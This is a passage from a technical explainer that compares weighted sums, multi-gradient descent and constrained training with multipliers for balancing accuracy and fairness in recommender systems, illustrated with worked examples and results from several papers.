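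The starting point can matter a lot. In the film example, the accuracy loss is x² and the fairness penalty is (1 − x)². The two gradients always oppose each other between x = 0 and x = 1, so training that starts there leaves x unchanged.

| Starting x | Final x | Accuracy loss | Fairness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

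Wherever the method stops between the ends, the formula gives β* = 1 − x, the weight that would have selected that point in an ordinary weighted sum. In effect, the method fits the weight to the result. A real recommender has many parameters, so its gradients rarely oppose each other exactly at the start, and both losses can improve for a long time. But the final compromise depends on the random starting vectors, the learning rate and the units of the losses.

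*Robust Causal Discovery under Imperfect Structural Constraints* counts it as an advantage that the method gives decision-makers a single solution instead of a curve. This is convenient if any reasonable compromise will do, but it's a drawback for an operator who wants a particular one.

### Multi-FR

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*, applied multi-gradient descent to recommenders. They argue that tuning weights by hand takes many runs and that a fixed weight can't suit every stage of training. Their system, Multi-FR, combines the pairwise accuracy loss with up to four fairness penalties.

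Two of the penalties compare NDCG between groups of users, either men and women or seven age groups. They do this at every list length from 1 to 20, so that good recommendations lower in the list can't make up for a group's poor ones near the top. The other two compare the exposure of film genres, or of more and less popular items, with a target based on relevance.

These penalties depend on ranks, which provide no gradient for training, so Multi-FR uses a smooth estimate of each item's rank. The estimate adds up a number between 0 and 1 for every other item, close to 1 if that item scores much higher and close to 0 if it scores much lower. For item-side fairness, Multi-FR also adds random noise to the scores so that similar items take turns near the top. After each batch of data, it calculates a gradient for every loss, finds the shortest combination of these gradients and uses it to take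 one training step. No simple formula gives this combination for three or more losses, so a solver applies the two-loss formula repeatedly.

The table shows how the top ten recommendations changed when Wu and colleagues added one user-side and one item-side penalty to a matrix-factorisation recommender.

| Dataset | Change in NDCG | Change in gap between user groups | Change in exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
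| MovieLens-100K | −4.6% | −27% | −32% |
| MovieLens-1M | −1.1% | −33% | −31% |
| Last.fm | −4.7% | −23% | −29% |

These are large gains in fairness for small losses of accuracy. But the size of the loss, 1.1% on one dataset and 4.7% on another, was not chosen by anyone, and a music service willing to lose only 2% cannot set that limit. Multi-FR also had smaller gaps than three earlier fairness methods, but all three had a higher NDCG on Last.fm, so its compromise was different but not strictly better.

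Wu and colleagues also compared Multi-FR with fixed weights, using one fairness penalty at a time. In their plots, Multi-FR achieves clearly better trade-offs than the fixed weights. However, the comparison is biased towards Multi-FR, because each fixed-weight point is an average of five runs, while each Multi-FR point is one run selected from five. If results are normally distributed across runs, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. The advantage from selection may be smaller here, because the selection rule uses only each run's largest loss.

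The selection rule also cancels much of the reduction in computation, because a developer who follows it trains five times and keeps one model. Training on MovieLens-1M took about three hours with one user-side penalty and seven hours with all four. Five runs with fixed weights would give the developer five different compromises to choose from.

Weights that change during training can also drift toward one objective. *Uncertain Multi-Objective Recommendation via Orthogonal Meta-Learning Enhanced Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a recommender with separate losses for accuracy, diversity and fairness. As training went on, the weights on accuracy and fairness fell sharply, leaving diversity dominant, and only the diversity loss reached a low value.

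### Does a plain sum do as well?

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested whether such methods beat simply adding up the losses. They trained networks to read pairs of digits, recognise 40 attributes of faces, interpret street scenes, and control a robot in 10 or 50 tasks. None of the several specialised methods they tested, including multi-gradient descent, consistently did better than the plain sum. This held even for street scenes, where one loss was about ten times smaller than another.

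The specialised methods usually need a separate gradient for every loss, which slows training. With 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with multi-gradient descent. The difference would be much smaller with two losses.

Kurin and colleagues suspect that earlier studies underestimated the plain sum because they did too little to stop it from overfitting, or learning quirks of the training data. Multi-gradient descent can stop wherever some weighted average of the gradients is zero, which includes every point where the plain sum stops and many that it would pass through. Stopping early reduces overfitting, as do standard techniques such as penalising large parameters. With those techniques added, the plain sum caught up. Kurin and colleagues offer this as only a partial explanation.

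The finding only partly carries over to fairness. On the face data, a network without protection against overfitting quickly approached the lowest training loss on all 40 tasks at once, so there was little to trade off. When accuracy and fairness conflict, as they often do, equal weights produce one particular compromise. The experiments are good evidence that a developer doesn't need a complicated optimiser to train on several losses, but they don't show that a plain sum gives the right amount of fairness.

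### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly supports Kurin and colleagues. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large studies in which weighted sums matched or beat specialised methods, but describes finding the best weights efficiently as a major open challenge.

*Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, from November 2026, includes a useful test with two losses. A network compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces. One loss measures reconstruction quality, and the other keeps the compressed codes regular. The table shows how far the reconstructions are from real photographs, so lower is better.

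| Training method | Distance from real images |
|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | 79.0 |
| Multi-gradient descent, no scaling | 296.2 |
| Multi-gradient descent, gradients of length 1 | 77.9 |
| Multi-gradient descent, gradients divided by loss | 46.6 |
| Multi-gradient descent, both kinds of scaling | 48.0 |

Results ranged from much worse to much better depending on the scaling. The version with gradients of length 1, which by the formula above always uses a weight of 0.5, did about as well as the fixed sum. The best version moved in the same direction as the fixed sum throughout training and differed only in step size. Its improvement may therefore come from faster learning, and a developer might get the same benefit by raising the fixed sum's learning rate.

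On a related set of face images, the multi-gradient method took 28% longer than the fixed sum when there were two losses and about 63% longer when there were three. The developer still had to choose weights for the losses before the method combined their gradients. The paper recommends starting with a well-tuned weighted sum and trying other methods only if its trade-offs are unsatisfactory.

The recent test closest to recommendation is in web search. *DeepMTL2R* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 21 methods for training a ranking model on several goals, and compares six of them on pairs of goals such as clicks and page quality. Methods that don't take a preference from the developer mostly ended up near the middle of the trade-off curve. The weighted Chebyshev method, which minimises the larger of two weighted errors, spread its results along the curve. It and a version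 of multi-gradient descent had the two best overall scores. None of the goals was fairness, but the results suggest that methods without a preference setting explore the curve poorly.

### Stating a limit

Constrained training starts from a different question. Instead of asking how much fairness counts relative to accuracy, it asks for the most accurate model with acceptable unfairness:

minimise A subject to F ≤ ε

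The constraint level ε is the highest permitted value of the fairness penalty F. The last section described a similar limit, which a developer applies to finished models after a sweep. Here, the model is trained to meet the limit.

The usual method adds the excess over the limit to the accuracy loss, with a multiplier λ:

A + λ(F − ε)

Training alternates between two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(F − ε))

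model ← model − learning rate × gradient of (A + λF)

The step size η controls how quickly the multiplier λ changes. When the fairness penalty F is above the limit ε, λ rises and the next model updates give more weight to fairness. When F is below ε, λ falls and the updates give relatively more weight to accuracy. The multiplier never goes below zero, because a negative value would reward unfairness.

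For the film example, we set the limit at 0.16 and η at 2. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the model reaches its best x for the current λ in every round, which is x = λ/(1 + λ).

| Round | λ | Equivalent β | Accuracy loss | Fairness penalty | Penalty minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.84 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.37 | 0.393 | 0.139 | −0.021 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 0.38 | 0.386 | 0.144 | −0.016 |
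| 10 | 1.52 | 0.40 | 0.364 | 0.158 | −0.002 |
| Final value | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |

The first model ignores fairness and its penalty far exceeds the limit, so training raises λ sharply to 1.68. That is too high, and training then gradually lowers λ to 0.4, where the penalty just meets the limit of 0.16 that the developer entered.

An ordinary fixed penalty is the same procedure with η = 0. The multiplier then keeps its starting value for the whole run, so the term −λε is constant and the limit no longer influences training.

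A limit on F also keeps the scale of the accuracy loss from affecting which model is selected. If someone multiplies the accuracy loss by four, a fixed λ of 1.5 selects a less fair model. Under constrained training, λ rises to 6 and x ends up at 0.6 as before. Changing the units of F still matters, but the developer can convert the limit to match.

The final multiplier also shows how much a stricter limit would increase the accuracy loss. At λ = 1.5, lowering the limit by 0.01 raises the accuracy loss by about 0.015. Constrained training therefore produces the trade-off rate that a developer has to guess in a weighted sum, and an operator can use it to decide whether the limit is worth the added accuracy loss.

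### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should use constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because training with a fixed weight can't reach some compromises. Their example is a trade-off curve shaped like a quarter circle. Constrained training with a modified multiplier update found the right point on that curve at every limit they tested.

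They also argue that tuning fixed coefficients takes repeated training runs. In one experiment, they wanted a digit-recognition network to use at most half of its connections, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Finding a suitable coefficient took seven training runs, two to bracket the target and five to close in on it. They say that overshooting the target can hurt performance, but all seven networks had at least 99.96% accuracy on the training data, so this experiment doesn't show that effect.

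Their third reason is accountability. A developer can lower a penalty coefficient and call it routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit openly relaxes the requirement. The change in DeepFair's recommended β from 0.4 to 0.5 looks like harmless rounding, but in the film example it is equivalent to raising the limit on unfairness from 0.16 to 0.25, which people would be more likely to question.

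### One grid, two ways to use it

To compare how hard the two approaches are to tune, Ramirez and colleagues used a small classification problem with 400 points split evenly between two classes. The model had to give the first class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers (zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100) both as fixed penalty coefficients and as step sizes for the multiplier.

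| Value | Probability with fixed coefficient | Accuracy | Probability with multiplier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50% | 70.0% | 84.25% |

Fifteen of the 20 step sizes came within a percentage point of the target, and no fixed coefficient did. The nearest coefficient, 2.15, overshot to 75% and had an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% for the multiplier. The five smallest step sizes missed the target because the multiplier grew too slowly or, at a step size of zero, not at all.

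Ramirez and colleagues concede in a footnote that a finer grid may well contain a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier settled within that range, at 1.83, so a developer who tried 1.83 as a fixed penalty might have met the target. Comparing the number of successes on a shared grid is also slightly odd, because a step size and a coefficient are different kinds of quantity. The range of successful step sizes is more convincing, since it runs from 0.00215 to 100, a factor of more than 46,000. A developer therefore hardly needs to tune the step size in this problem.

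The target itself lowered accuracy considerably, from 99.75% without it. Constrained training still involved the trade-off, but it found a model at the requested point without a search. Each run took about 5% longer than with a fixed penalty (5.68 seconds against 5.40), and under 2% longer in the experiment with network connections.

This is a simple linear model, scored on the same artificial data used to train it. A recommender is harder, because its losses are noisier and its fairness penalty may compare a large group with a very small one.

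### When a limit is the wrong tool

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is more suitable than a limit for a soft preference with no natural threshold, such as wanting recommendations to include somewhat more new musicians. With a limit, one recommender could be acceptable and another unacceptable even though listeners would notice no difference between them. Once the model meets the limit, training also stops pushing it to become fairer, even if further improvement would reduce accuracy by almost nothing.

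Multipliers can oscillate. In the simplified film example, λ settles only if its step size is below about 15.6. At a step size of 20, λ changes too much in response to each violation, and the fairness penalty keeps swinging between roughly 0.07 and 0.25. The standard remedy is to make λ depend on how quickly the violation is changing as well as on its size, but this damping adds another setting to tune. Small batches of data can also keep the multiplier from settling, because the measured fairness gap may be above the limit in one batch and below it in the next by chance.

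A limit met on the training data may also fail on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that fixed penalties have the same weakness, which is true, but a stated limit may give people more confidence than is justified. Checking the limit properly takes a lot of test data. Under the second section's bound on sampling error, a hit ratio measured on 100 minority users can be as much as 13.6 percentage points from its true value, so a sample that small can't verify a two-point limit on the gap between groups.

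### A recommender with a limit on accuracy

The limit can apply to accuracy instead. *Fairly Recommending with Social Attributes* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced SoFA, which makes a recommender as fair as possible without letting the accuracy loss exceed a threshold. One of its fairness measures compares how often the system recommends each group of items. A second measure also counts the followers or friends of the people who see the items, since a video shown to someone with many followers may spread further.

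SoFA combines a limit on the accuracy loss with multi-gradient descent. While the loss is within the limit, each step uses the shortest combination of the two fairness gradients. If the loss exceeds the limit, SoFA adds the accuracy gradient to the combination. It recalculates the multiplier on accuracy at each step, so past violations don't accumulate as they do in the update rule above. SoFA also divides the possible results into five regions and trains a separate model for each, which gives the operator a choice between the two kinds of fairness.

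Jin and colleagues recommend setting the limit at the loss of the original accuracy-only recommender. If that recommender had the lowest possible loss, that limit would leave little or no room for fairness, but ordinary training usually stops short of that point.

SoFA was tested on video clicks from KuaiRec and product ratings from Epinions. The comparison below leaves out the five regions to show the effect of the limit. Unfairness is the harmonic mean (a kind of average) of the two fairness errors.

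| Method | KuaiRec NDCG@5 | KuaiRec unfairness | Epinions NDCG@5 | Epinions unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recommender | 0.2426 | 0.1037 | 0.0443 | 0.0268 |
| Fixed weights on both penalties | 0.2369 | 0.0132 | 0.0448 | 0.0176 |
| Multi-gradient descent, no limit | 0.2229 | 0.0107 | 0.0446 | 0.0161 |
| Multi-gradient descent with limit | 0.2412 | 0.0074 | 0.0447 | 0.0164 |

On KuaiRec, adding the limit recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced unfairness by almost a third. On Epinions it made practically no difference, perhaps because the model rarely exceeded the limit. Fixed weights did reasonably well on both datasets.

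With the five regions, the limit was less dependable. On KuaiRec, NDCG stayed within 4% of the original in every region, whereas without the limit it fell by 7% to 13%. But in one region on Epinions, NDCG fell from 0.0443 to 0.0185, a loss of 58%, even with the limit. With a different pair of fairness measures, NDCG fell by 33% in one region on KuaiRec.

The limit applies to the pairwise loss on training data, and NDCG@5 on test data may not follow that loss. The stopping rule may also have contributed. Jin and colleagues ended training when the fairness score had not improved for five epochs, so some runs may have ended with the loss still over the limit.

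A further test on KuaiRec used limits of 1.1 and 1.2 times the original value, with 100 runs for each. NDCG fell as the limit became looser, so the limit gives an operator some control over accuracy, but an operator who promises that NDCG will fall by at most 3% still has to measure it.

### From a weight to a limit

With constrained training, people still have to make a choice, but they choose a fairness requirement instead of a value of β. A job site could require that women receive at least 45% of the views of well-paid adverts, or that the hit ratio for women be no more than two percentage points below that for men. Job seekers, employers and regulators can discuss these figures without knowing how the recommender works, which would be much harder with a value of β.

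This advantage depends on what the limit measures. A limit of −0.65 per user on an adversarial penalty is as hard to interpret as a weight. Training often needs a smooth substitute for the quantity people care about, such as estimated shares of attention instead of actual views. The developer then has to check the real quantity on new data and tighten the training limit if that quantity misses its target.

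A limit can also be impossible to meet. In the film example, a limit of exactly zero makes the multiplier grow forever, because the penalty approaches zero but never reaches it. Ramirez and colleagues point out that this endless growth is a useful warning that the limit can't be met. The people who set the limit then have to relax it or change something else, such as the data or the range of items.
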